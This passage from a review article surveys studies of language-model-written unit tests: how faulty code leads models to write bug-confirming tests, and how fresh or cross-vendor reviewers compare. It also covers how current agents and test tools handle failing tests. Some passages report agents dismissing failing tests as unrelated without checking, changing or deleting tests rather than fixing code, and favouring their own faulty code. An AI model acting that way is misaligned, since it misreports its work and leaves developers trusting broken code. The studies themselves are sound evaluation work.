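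The rate is also per test, while developers usually get a whole suite. The models wrote about 11 tests for each method. On average, 62 of the 318 methods (about one in five) received at least one bug-confirming test, and only 45 (one in seven) received at least one bug-revealing test. The balance varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote bug-confirming tests for 89 methods and bug-revealing tests for 45, while Qwen3-Coder-Plus wrote bug-confirming tests for 43 and bug-revealing tests for 58.

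These two groups of methods can overlap, because a suite may contain both kinds of test. One test then fails on the faulty code and the other passes. A developer who investigates the failure could find the bug, but the test that passed will fail once they repair it.

Repairing failed tests shifted the balance further toward tests that confirm bugs. Over three rounds, Zhao and colleagues gave the model error messages and asked it to revise the tests that had failed. When the code was faulty, this added an average of about 32 bug-confirming tests and 18 bug-revealing ones.

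These rates apply only to methods that have a bug. If one method in 20 in a project were faulty, and one in five of those received a bug-confirming test, about one in 100 of all its methods would have such a test. But for a developer who wants to know whether a particular method is faulty, the more relevant comparison is between the one in seven chance that the tests reveal the bug, if there is one, and the one in five chance that some test confirms it.

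### Scoring the same test beside different code

The counts compare tests that models wrote under different conditions. Zhao and colleagues also took finished tests and measured how likely a model found each one when only the code in the prompt changed. They used this score:

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

T is the test, |T| is its number of tokens, and C is the code in the prompt. P is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the code and all earlier tokens of the test. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities over all the test's tokens, so a long test doesn't score worse just for being long. The score is always negative, and a score closer to zero means the model assigns higher probabilities to the test's tokens.

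Companies with closed models don't share these probabilities, so the researchers used three open models as scorers. Each scored only tests written by other companies' models, since a model might favour its own style. With DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer, bug-confirming tests averaged −1.21 beside the faulty code and −1.31 beside the repaired code. For bug-revealing tests, the average was higher beside the repaired code, at −1.23 compared with −1.30 beside the faulty code. The other two scorers showed the same pattern.

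A difference of 0.1 per token adds up to 5 on the logarithmic scale over a test of 50 tokens, which makes the whole test about 150 times as likely.

The counts could differ for faulty code simply because the model chooses different inputs to test. The score keeps the input and the rest of the test the same, and faulty code still makes the bug-confirming test more likely. This fits the explanation that models take expected results from nearby code as they write.

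This evidence does not prove that explanation. Most of the bug-confirming tests came from models that had seen the faulty code, so the tests may resemble that code in ways unrelated to the expected result. The score covers every token, including names and set-up lines, and the published averages don't isolate the token that states the expected result. Zhao and colleagues call the evidence "model-internal", but the probabilities show only what the model is likely to write, not how it arrives at that output.

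### Reasoning models followed the bug more often

In the Java experiment, models that reason at length before answering did worse on faulty code than models that answer directly. On average, 4.61% of the reasoning models' tests confirmed the bug and 2.54% revealed it, compared with 2.94% and 3.51% for the other models. When the prompt contained the repaired code, the reasoning models did better, with 8.99% of their tests revealing the bug against 7.96% for the others.

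The two groups contain different models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet were tested both with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, the share of bug-confirming tests rose from 3.22% to 3.92% for Gemini and from 3.55% to 4.14% for Claude, while the share of bug-revealing tests fell for both.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models which understand code better can be easier to mislead. To predict what `StringUtils.equals` returns for a `String` and a `StringBuilder`, a model has to know how Java's built-in comparison treats different types. A weaker model might assume that two objects containing the same text are equal, and write the correct test because it overlooks what the code does. A stronger model works out the actual result and writes it into the assertion. Across the 13 settings, the share of bug-revealing tests written from repaired code correlated positively (0.72)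 with the share of bug-confirming tests written from faulty code.

Huang and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model writes code and how much wrong code misled it. Their models were older, and writing code is a different ability from predicting its output, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. GPT-5-mini's results in the judging task fit Zhao and colleagues' suggestion, since it was the most accurate model when shown correct code and its accuracy fell the most when it was shown faulty code. But 13 settings of related models are a small sample.

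In a separate trial, Zhao and colleagues told the models to analyse the code for mistakes first, but left the faulty code in the prompt. For the reasoning models, the average number of bug-revealing tests rose from 97 to 138, and the number of bug-confirming tests rose from 173 to 198.

### What correct code gives away

Comparing a model's results on faulty and repaired code mixes two effects. Faulty code may mislead the model, and repaired code helps it because the model can read the expected result from the code. In practice, someone who needs to find a bug doesn't have the repaired code.

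Compared with a control that showed no method body, showing the faulty body more than doubled the number of bug-confirming tests, from 64 to 138, but hardly changed the number of bug-revealing tests, which went from 95 to 104. So the large gap in bug-revealing tests between faulty and repaired code comes mostly from the help that repaired code gives. Zhao and colleagues write that faulty code suppresses such tests, but by this comparison the suppression is slight and appears only in the number of methods with at least one bug-revealing test, which fell from 55 without the body to 45 with the faulty one.

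The control is imperfect because models often had to guess without the method body, and only 57% of their tests passed on either version. On average, models still wrote bug-confirming tests for 29 methods whose code they couldn't see, which shows that a model can confirm a bug without copying the method's code. The models may have made the same wrong assumption as the human programmer, or picked it up from the surrounding code.

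Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, show how much a model gains from knowing the repair. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of each of 29 real Python bugs and the change that fixed it. The model's tests caught 20 of the bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The people who wrote those tests didn't know about the bugs, so, as Vathana and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't mean that the model is the better tester. They recommend the method for writing a regression test after someone has fixed a bug.

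Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took developers' tests for 36 recent Java bugs, removed the assertions, and asked GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder to write new ones. Each test already triggered the bug, so the models only had to state the correct result. They weren't told that the code was faulty.

When the prompt included the whole faulty class, the models wrote a bug-revealing assertion in 54% of runs. In the Java experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where the models also had to find the input, the figure was only 3% of tests. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding an input that triggers the bug, and that models can often tell what should happen once they have one.

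The opening of a developer's test may also hint at the answer. In one example, a test copies a list of permitted web-page attributes, adds an entry named "invalidAttribute" to the original, and checks the copy. A reader can guess from this that the copy shouldn't change. When the models saw the opening of the test but not the code, they still succeeded in 41% of the runs.

Adding the faulty method raised the share of assertions that compiled from 49% to 59%, but the success rate stayed almost the same, at 40%. So among the assertions that compiled, the share that revealed the bug fell from about 83% to 68%. This fits the idea that faulty code misleads the models, but the comparison is rough because the assertions that compiled when the models saw no code may belong to easier cases.

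### When the model expects the usual program

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) found many tests that did not follow the code the model was given. They started with programs that people had written for programming contests and kept those that passed all of a model's tests. They then made small changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and asked the same model in a fresh session to write tests for the changed program. They also made a second set of edits that were harmless. In total, the study covered 22,374 program variants and eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

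One program reads a number *n* and then *n* words, and counts how many different words there are. The researchers changed its loop to ignore the last word. The prompt asked GPT-5.2 for passing tests based entirely on the code, but the model wrote a test with ten different words and expected the answer 10, though the changed program returns 9.

Of 119,163 tests that models wrote for programs with changed behaviour, 23,977 failed, and more than 99% of those passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues treat each change as a new requirement, so they consider these tests mistakes and attribute them to patterns the models had memorised. If the changes are bugs instead, about 20% of all the tests reveal them.

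Memorization is a plausible explanation, since the contest programs are public. But a model could also infer what a program is for, just as a person who had never seen the word counter might expect it to count every word. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The 99% figure covers only tests that fail on the changed program, and a test that confirms the bug would pass. Any bug-confirming tests are therefore among the 95,186 that passed, and Haroon and colleagues don't separate them from the neutral ones. Their result shows that models often resist a planted fault in a familiar program, but not how often they accept one.

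The kind of fault matters too. A bug that ignores the last word changes the output for many inputs, and the program's purpose is easy to guess. The bug in `StringUtils.equals` appears only when the method compares two different types of text. In a company's private code, the model may be unable to recall an original version or guess what the code is meant to do, as with the shop's threshold of 50.

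The models' training data may also have affected the Java experiment. Defects4J is public, so the models may have seen its repaired code and human-written tests. That would help them write bug-revealing tests from faulty code, so the results for unfamiliar code could be worse. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that the models simply recalled the tests, because the models performed better when given a description instead of the code.

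Most of the faults in these experiments came from human programmers or from tools that planted them. Only Huang and colleagues used wrong code that models had written, and the models they tested lost about half as much accuracy when the wrong code was their own. A current coding agent's faults may be subtler than a swapped operator, and may come from a misunderstanding that the agent would repeat in its tests.

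Newer models have replaced all those in these studies, and it's hard to predict whether they write more or fewer bug-confirming tests. A model that is better at inferring what a program is for should write fewer, but one that is better at predicting what faulty code returns could write more, as the reasoning models did.

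## Experiments on who writes the tests, and when

Other researchers have tested models on bugs that models made themselves, or kept the program the same and changed who tested it. Their results are relevant to whether users of coding assistants should ask for the tests in the same conversation as the code, and whether they should ask the same model.

### Tests written in the coding session

Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much a coding session weakens the tests that follow it. They had five models solve programming tasks from the public collections HumanEval+ (164 short Python problems), MBPP (974 beginner tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that draw on 139 software libraries). The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten solutions per task, with a setting that encouraged variety.

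The researchers discarded any of these solutions that were correct, crashed, or failed more than half of the collection's own tests. If several faulty solutions to a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The resulting programs, like the shop's shipping function, were right for most inputs and wrong for some.

The models then wrote tests in two situations. In the first, the conversation contained the task, the faulty program as the model's own reply, and a request for unit tests. In the second, a new session contained only the task description. The model could repair tests that didn't run, but it couldn't revise a test in response to the program failing it. The researchers counted a fault as detected if at least one test was bug-revealing.

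Tests written in the coding session detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the task description alone detected about 25%. The researchers also tried a new session with the faulty code pasted into the prompt, and three prompting techniques meant to improve the model's reasoning. All of these did worse than the description alone. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

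| Model | Coding session | New session with the code | Summary first | Chain of thought | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.8 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.7 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.6 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Average | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 |

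Konstantinou and colleagues report average differences of 11.7 points for the coding session and 13.4 for chain of thought, but their own figures for the five models average 12.7 and 14.4. These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion, since every difference in the table is in the same direction and statistically significant.

The first two columns are nearly the same, which suggests that the harm comes from seeing the code and not from the conversation around it. A developer who opens a new session but pastes in the code therefore gains little. When the prompt included the code, adding the task description raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference wasn't significant for any model, even though the description was the only thing in the prompt that could have shown the code to be wrong.

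If 20% of programs had such a bug and correct programs always passed, a pass would lower the chance of a bug to 17.7% with tests from the coding session and to 15.8% with tests from the description. Both sets of tests would do better on ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed the easy ones.

Even when they couldn't see the code, the models missed three quarters of these faults. Some of the faults only show up with an unusual input that few testers would think of, and in other cases the model may have misread the task again. The 14% figure may be too high for an ordinary coding session, where an assistant can also rewrite a test that fails.

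The result held for the MBPP tasks when the researchers deliberately worsened the task descriptions. They used three sets of worsened descriptions, which left out details, used vaguer words or changed the formatting. Tests written from these still detected between 10.6 and 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original descriptions and the code together. For some models, tests from the worsened descriptions did better than tests from the originals alone, though not consistently.

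### Why more reasoning did not help

One of the three prompting techniques has the model summarise the code before writing tests. Chain-of-thought prompting has it reason step by step about what the program should do and which cases to test. The self-checking technique, chain of verification, has the model write its tests and then answer questions meant to expose mistakes in them.

None of these methods removes the faulty code from the prompt, which is probably why they failed. A model summarizing the faulty shipping function would write that orders over 50 ship free, and a test based on that summary would expect a fee of 5 for an order of exactly 50. Step-by-step reasoning can go wrong in the same way if the model traces what the code does. When the model checks its finished tests, the faulty code is still in the prompt, so tests that match the bug can look correct.

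Chain-of-thought prompting and self-checking led to more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-checking and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 reason before they answer even without a special prompt, and their fault detection fell about as much as that of the models that don't.

### Triggered faults that the tests accepted

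To find out what was wrong with the tests, Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how many faults they triggered, whatever result the tests expected.

Tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults of all the conditions but detected the most. Models that saw the code chose good inputs, and may have had an advantage because the code shows which values are worth trying. Their tests triggered faults but failed to detect them because of the expected results the models wrote.

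Coverage can't explain the difference either. Average line coverage was between 95% and just over 99% for every model, whether it wrote the tests in the coding session or from the description alone. So the assertions are the most likely cause, though Konstantinou and colleagues acknowledge they did not examine them directly. A test that triggers a fault without detecting it doesn't necessarily confirm the bug. It may expect a value that neither the buggy nor the correct version returns, or its check may be too loose to distinguish their outputs. The number of triggered but undetected faults is therefore an upper limit on how many bugs the tests confirmed.

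### A fresh checker and a checker from another company

Sion and April kept the program the same and changed who tested it. They fixed their two main hypotheses and their method of analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. They used three small Python web services, each with ten written requirements. One stores documents and takes payments, one handles room bookings, and one handles equipment loans. Mistral and Qwen models that took no other part in the experiment wrote the last two services.

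Claude Sonnet 5.5, the builder, received the specification and a few simple tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and revised its work for up to five rounds. A verifier, either Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh context or GPT-5.5, then wrote more tests without seeing the builder's conversation or tests. Sion and April repeated this five times for each service and ran all the tests on 46 faulty versions of the services, each with one small planted error that the simple tests didn't catch.

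| Who wrote the tests | What the tester saw | Faults detected | Tests that wrongly failed correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification and its own code | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

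The first hypothesis was that a verifier in a fresh context, working from the specification and then from the code, would detect more faults than the builder's tests. The verifier did better on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the benefit was uneven, and for the lending service, the builder and every fresh verifier of the same model found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

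If an app resends a payment because the connection dropped, the payment service must not charge the customer twice. It recognises the repeat by a key sent with the request, which the specification ties to the customer. A planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again and retried could be charged twice. A similar fault affected the markers that keep a reader's place in a long list of documents. The builder's own program handled both cases correctly, but its tests didn't cover them, so they missed both faults in all five runs. The fresh verifier caught them 6 times out of 10.

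The builder's program was correct in all 15 runs, so its tests had no bug to confirm. The experiment shows only that a fresh checker tests cases the builder left out. A tester can safely take expected results from correct code, which may be why seeing the code helped the verifier here, although it did so much harm in the trial by Konstantinou and colleagues.

Part of the gain may come from the extra effort rather than the fresh context. The full verifier used about 126,000 tokens per run on top of the builder's work, and it could add tests after seeing which small changes to the program its suite had missed. The builder didn't get a second round of testing with the same help.

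The second hypothesis was that the choice of company would matter, in either direction. GPT-5.5 did worse than the fresh Claude on 13 faults and better on none. Sion and April point out that they compared only one pair of models, so they can't separate the effect of changing companies from that of using a weaker tester. GPT-5.5 also used little more than half as many tokens. The experiment couldn't test the usual argument for using another company's model, which is that it won't share the builder's mistakes, because the builder hadn't made any.

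Other evidence on that argument is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less, whereas Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on wrong answers as their accuracy rose.

### The price of independent tests

A fresh checker also raises false alarms. Sion and April used a rule that blocks a release if any test fails. With the full verifier's tests, this rule blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs.

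Most of these alarms came from a mistake in the researchers' own software, which couldn't run tests that take their inputs from a list and recorded each one as a failure. In one case, the builder responded to these failures by pointing out that the verifier's tests were being called without their inputs, and left its program unchanged. After Sion and April corrected the mistake, the gate still blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs with the full verifier's tests and in 6 of 15 with tests from the specification alone.

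Fewer than 1% of the full verifier's tests were wrong, but a suite contains many tests, and one wrong test is enough to block a release. Most of the wrong tests required behavior that the specification left open. For example, some required the service to accept passwords made of characters that a computer can't encode.

The verifier also pointed out gaps in the specification, which the builder's tests didn't do. Working from the specification alone, it raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. In four out of five runs for the document service, it asked whether the rule to ignore case applied to letters outside the basic English alphabet. Answering a question like this could clear up a misunderstanding before it gets into both the code and the tests. For the shop, the question would be whether "over 50" includes an order of exactly 50.

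### When a model's own test works as well

Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *VIBEPASS* that a model repairs a faulty program at least as well with a test it has just written as with one from outside, which seems to conflict with these results. They used 173 faulty programs that models had written for 76 competition problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. They asked models to repair the programs with no test, with an "external" test, or with a test that the model wrote just before the repair.

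The claim rests on the cases in which both tests were valid, a median of 89 programs per model. With their own tests, models repaired 64.2% of these programs, compared with 57.8% with external tests. With no test at all, they repaired 63.9%, so even here their own tests barely helped. Over all the programs, the order changes:

| Test given to the model | Programs repaired, both tests valid | Programs repaired, all cases |
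|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 47.6% |
| External | 57.8% | 45.9% |
| Its own | 64.2% | 41.6% |

A wrong or useless test can misdirect the repair, which probably explains why using either kind of test gave worse results than using none across all cases.

The external tests came from an earlier part of the same study, in which the models wrote tests for these programs. The quality of those tests differs from model to model. Each model seems to have received a test that it had written itself in a separate session, so the experiment compares two sessions of one model and does not measure the effect of having a different author.

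The tasks also differ in that Bansal and colleagues told the models the program had a bug. Even though the models could see the faulty code, 61.3% of the tests revealed the bug. Konstantinou and colleagues used different bugs and models, so the gap between 61% and 14% means little by itself. But Bansal and colleagues also measured how often the models found an input that triggered the bug. The models did so in 63.8% of cases, so once they had such an input they nearly always wrote the right expected result.

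The models in the other trial seem to have failed at that step. A model can apparently work out the right answer even with faulty code in front of it, if it has a reason to distrust the code. In an ordinary session nobody can supply that reason, because nobody knows yet whether there is a bug. When the models had to decide for themselves whether the code had a bug, they both recognised the bug and wrote a test that revealed it in 49.9% of cases.

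So both sets of results can be right. A test from the same session can help a model repair a bug it already knows about, but be a poor way to find out whether there is one. Steinberger's case for asking for tests in the same conversation is somewhat different, since he values the problems that the model notices while it writes them. *VIBEPASS* can't measure that benefit, because the models knew about the bug even when they wrote no test. Steinberger also asks, in a remark that *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* quotes, whether developers really write a test for every fix themselves. If they don't, a model's poor test may cover a fix that would otherwise have had no test.

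### Writing the tests first

Konstantinou and colleagues call writing tests from the description alone a "test-driven workflow", after the practice of writing tests before code. But no model in their trial then wrote code to pass those tests. In real test-first work, the tests become part of the instructions for the code, so any mistake in them can spread to it.

In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured how far the effect of wrong expected outputs spreads. They gave five open models a task description with up to three example inputs and their expected outputs. The expected outputs were correct in some prompts, and in others the researchers had changed them to wrong values of the same type. They then checked the programs on inputs that weren't in the prompt.

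| Qwen3.8-27B, programs that were correct | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Description and correct examples | 94.3% | 79.5% |
| Description and wrong examples | 64.3% | 47.4% |

This model scored about 30 points lower with wrong examples than with correct ones on one collection, and 32 points lower on the other. Compared with the description alone, correct examples raised its scores by only 5 and 9 points, while wrong ones lowered them by 25 and 24. On harder competition problems, wrong examples lowered scores by about 11 points.

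The weaker models lost less from wrong examples. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's scores with correct and wrong examples differed by only about 8 points on each of the first two collections. A model that relies more on tests gains more from correct ones and loses more from wrong ones, much as the models that were better at reading code were more likely to copy its bugs.

These wrong examples contradicted the description, which a model's own mistaken tests usually won't do. A model that has misread the request will write tests that match its misreading, and it might have written the same wrong code without them. The experiment is closer to a case in which the test writer makes a mistake and the code writer would otherwise have written correct code.

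A second experiment used requests that can be read in two ways. For example, "Remove duplicates from a list" doesn't say whether to keep the original order or sort the result. Another of the 20 ambiguities was the shop's problem of whether a threshold includes the value equal to it. Liang and colleagues kept the description and inputs the same and changed only the expected outputs to indicate which reading they wanted. A model succeeded if it wrote the right program for each reading.

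Qwen3.8-27B did so in 65.8% of cases and the two weakest models in 11.1%. When the researchers stated the rule in words, Qwen3.8-27B got both programs right every time. If a developer at the shop wants an order of exactly 50 to ship free, a correct test will often convey that, but a plain sentence was more reliable for these models.

Liang and colleagues compared sets of three tests that caught 92% of a collection of faulty programs with other sets that caught 62%. When given the tests as instructions, models wrote correct programs about as often with the stronger sets as with the weaker ones.

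### What a pass means for current agents

None of these trials used today's strongest models. Two larger studies from late 2026 did. Neither study compared tests written in the coding session with tests written in a fresh one, but both recorded how often work that passed an agent's own tests was correct.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents series of 20 requests reconstructed from the histories of 140 real Python projects. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Each request opened a new conversation, in which the agent wrote both the code and its tests, working on the code it had left from earlier requests. Hidden tests from the projects' developers then checked the result.

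The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run accounted for 59% of the failures. Together, these figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run, so a passing run was almost no help in predicting whether a submission would pass the hidden tests.

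In about a sixth of all recorded failures, the hidden test was stricter than the specification or contradicted it, according to a model's review of doubtful cases. No test based on the specification could have predicted these failures.

In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when agents stayed in one long session. Ten agents built 73 software features in two to ten stages each, in four programming languages. The code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour in 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, and in 45.2% of those that ended with a failing test. Among agents on the same stage of the same task, the gap was 5 percentage points.

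The agents' testing may still have been useful. Both studies recorded the last result before the agent stopped, and by then the agent may have fixed bugs that earlier runs had exposed. But the figures do show that someone who sees only a final pass learns little from it. A final failure was also uninformative, and the agents seldom took one seriously. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended in failure, the agent declared the failure unrelated to its own work or older than it, and in only 23 of those 321 had it run the test on the earlier code to check.

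Wang and colleagues also looked at stages in which an agent's tests had covered every requirement and passed, although the new behaviour was wrong. Excluding stages that built on earlier failures left 239 cases. In 54% of these the agent had used the wrong logic or misread the specification, and in 24% it had missed a case or left part of the work undone. The researchers checked 60 cases by hand. In these, the agents had tested the right requirement but expected the wrong result, although they had the information they needed. The specifications stated or implied the result that the hidden test required in 46 cases, and it followed from the existing code in the other 14.

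### Current models as fresh reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta also tested the remedy that Sion and April recommend. They collected 109 faulty solutions from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct solution to the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all the solutions in fresh sessions, without being told who had written them, and could write and run its own tests.

The Claude, GLM and Kimi reviewers accepted between 77% and 95% of the faulty work, while the three GPT reviewers rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct work. Depending on the reviewer, only 2% to 13% of the test suites they wrote failed the faulty version and passed the matching correct version.

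This is far below the 95% in Sion and April's trial, but they used planted faults, and their verifier worked from a correct program. Cuadron and Gupta used real mistakes that an agent had already missed, and their reviewers could see the faulty code. A fresh context gives much less protection under those conditions, which fits what Konstantinou and colleagues found when they pasted faulty code into a new session.

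Some models accepted faulty code much more often when it was their own. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty code but only 37% to 52% of the faulty code by other models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. The GPT models were also about 30 points less likely to reject their own *correct* code, so they seem to have been more lenient toward code of their own kind whether it was right or wrong. Using a different model as the reviewer would therefore catch more faulty code but also reject much more correct code.

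In these larger projects too, tests written without access to the code often reject correct programs. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the specification alone, as in the best condition of the trial by Konstantinou and colleagues. The correct human-written code passed only 30% to 56% of these suites. Sion and April's result was not much better, with 9 of 15 correct programs passing tests written from the specification alone. Konstantinou and colleagues count only the faults that tests detect, so their 25% doesn't include the time a developer would spend on these false alarms.

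## What test-writing tools keep, and how long it stays in a project

Most of the experiments so far counted every test a model wrote. A developer who uses a test-writing tool sees only some of the tests, because the tool runs them first and discards many. If the code has a bug, the tool's rule for choosing which tests to keep can discard the ones that exposed it.

### The loop that keeps what passes

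Many tools follow a pattern that Meta used in TestGen-LLM. As Sion and April describe it, that tool accepts a new test only if the test builds, passes reliably and raises coverage, and most candidates fail at least one of these conditions. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, set out the steps of CoverAgent, an open-source tool based on the same idea:

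1. Measure the coverage of the existing tests, if there are any.
2. Have the model write several new tests.
3. Discard the tests that don't compile or run.
4. Discard the tests that fail on the present code.
5. Discard the tests that don't raise coverage.
6. Start again, discouraging the model from writing tests like the ones that failed, until coverage reaches the target or the rounds run out.

CoverUp, a research tool for Python, prompts the model to write tests that execute specific lines of code no test has run yet. If a test fails, CoverUp sends the error to the model and prompts it for a corrected version.

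Suppose either tool is given the faulty shipping function, and the model writes a test that expects an order of exactly 50 to ship free. The test fails because the code returns a fee of 5. CoverAgent discards the test, which leaves the bug untested, and steers the model away from writing similar ones. CoverUp reports the failure to the model, and the quickest way to make the test pass is to change the expected fee from 0 to 5, which would make the test confirm the bug instead of revealing it.

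A tool that drops every failing test drops all the tests that reveal bugs, so a better model wouldn't solve this. The remaining tests are either neutral or confirm bugs, and the coverage condition doesn't distinguish between the two.

The rule exists because many failing tests are wrong. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that about a fifth of the generated tests didn't compile and about half failed, probably in most cases because the expected result was wrong. If the code is correct, all of these failures are false alarms, and a developer who had to investigate them all would waste a lot of time.

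### 287 faulty student programs

Mathews and Nagappan tried the rule on 287 faulty programs that students at the National University of Singapore had written for four exercises in an introductory Python course. Each program passed at least one of the course's tests and failed at least one. CoverAgent and CoverUp, both running on GPT-4o, wrote tests for each program from scratch. So did GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested tests without running them.

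The researchers then ran each finished suite on the faulty program and on a correct solution to the same exercise.

| Result of the whole suite | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty program, passes on the correct one | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails on both | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes on both | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Passes on the faulty program, fails on the correct one | 12 (4.2%) | 171 (59.6%) | 62 (68.1%) |
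| Programs with a suite | 287 | 287 | 91 |

Despite the zeros, the model behind CoverAgent and CoverUp did write tests that exposed bugs. Mathews and Nagappan found that CoverAgent had rejected 470 candidate tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one, and CoverUp had rejected 400. For 196 programs, CoverUp delivered no tests because the model couldn't repair its failing ones, which is less misleading for a developer than a suite that passes.

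These figures count suites, and a suite passes only if every test in it passes. One bug-confirming test among ten neutral ones is enough to put a suite in the fourth row. So the 59.6% doesn't mean that six in ten of CoverAgent's tests confirmed a bug.

Counting suites instead of individual tests may also make Copilot look better than it was. A suite with one test that revealed the bug and another that confirmed it failed on both programs, so it was counted in the second row. Between 12 and 78 of Copilot's suites could therefore have contained a bug-confirming test. Of the 27 Copilot suites that passed on the faulty program, 12 (44%) confirmed the bug, which is not far from the other two tools' rates. The tools differ more clearly in the top row, where Copilot's user would have seen a useful failure for 194 of the 287 programs and CoverAgent's user for none.

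Mathews and Nagappan also give an example without a filter. A function called `find_sum` should add two numbers, but it adds an extra 1. Copilot wrote five tests for it, and all five expected a wrong sum copied from the code, such as 4 for the numbers 1 and 2. A tool with a filter would keep such tests and reject one that expected 3.

Two bugs from well-known open-source projects show other ways to lose a useful test. For more than three years, SymPy, a mathematics library, omitted the initial dot from its Morse code for the digit 1. When Mathews and Nagappan gave the faulty code to CoverAgent and CoverUp, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1. In Django, a web framework, a function crashed on dates that included a time zone. The tools reached their coverage targets and stopped before properly testing different time zones.

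The students' programs were short, and the tools had only the code, not the text of the exercise. The model is also two years old. The exact percentages probably wouldn't carry over to a large project with a current model, but the tools would still lose tests that reveal bugs, because that follows from the rule alone.

### What newer tools and agents do with a failing test

According to Charoosaei and colleagues, generators built on language models still treat the code as correct, and repair or discard the tests that fail. *TestMap* (2026) presents a system that instead keeps failed candidate tests on record, since a failure may point to a defect in the code or to behaviour that nobody has defined. The system also records repairs, because a test that passed only after several corrections is different evidence from one that passed at the first attempt.

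Coding agents have no fixed filter, but the way they work can have a similar effect. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) examined how Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode update a project's tests after its code has changed. All three ran the tests, repaired the ones that failed and ran them again. This worked for tests that the change had broken, but not for tests that still passed without properly checking the new behaviour, because nothing prompted the agents to look at them. In one case, Codex CLI stopped once all the tests passed with adequate coverage, although an outdated test remained.

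A bug-confirming test passes too, so nothing prompts an agent that works this way to check it. In the Java experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the repair rounds produced more bug-confirming tests than bug-revealing ones. Agents have sometimes changed or deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code, though Milanese and colleagues couldn't establish whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

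### Planting faults in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

Charoosaei and colleagues measured what the loop does in large projects and what happens to its tests afterwards. They used 145 pull requests, or proposed changes, that maintainers had reviewed and merged into three Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, IBM's Qiskit for quantum computing, and pandas for data analysis.

The researchers used the merged code as the reference version and created 60,780 mutants of it by making small changes, such as replacing one comparison with another, in or near the functions that each pull request had modified. They ran the project's existing tests and removed every mutant these caught, since a developer would have noticed those faults before merging. SciPy's and Qiskit's tests caught more than half of the mutants they could run, and pandas' tests caught 16%.

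Some of the remaining mutants might have behaved exactly like the original, leaving no fault to find. To remove these, the researchers showed a model each mutant alongside the original and gave it eight attempts to write a test that distinguished the two. They kept only the mutants for which it succeeded.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as the test-writing tool. It was given the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the differences between the two, but not the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to revise it until it passed and covered those lines. An ordinary tool would have discarded any test that still failed, but Charoosaei and colleagues kept the last attempt if it covered the lines, to see what such a tool loses.

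| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-confirming | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Bug-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Neutral | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
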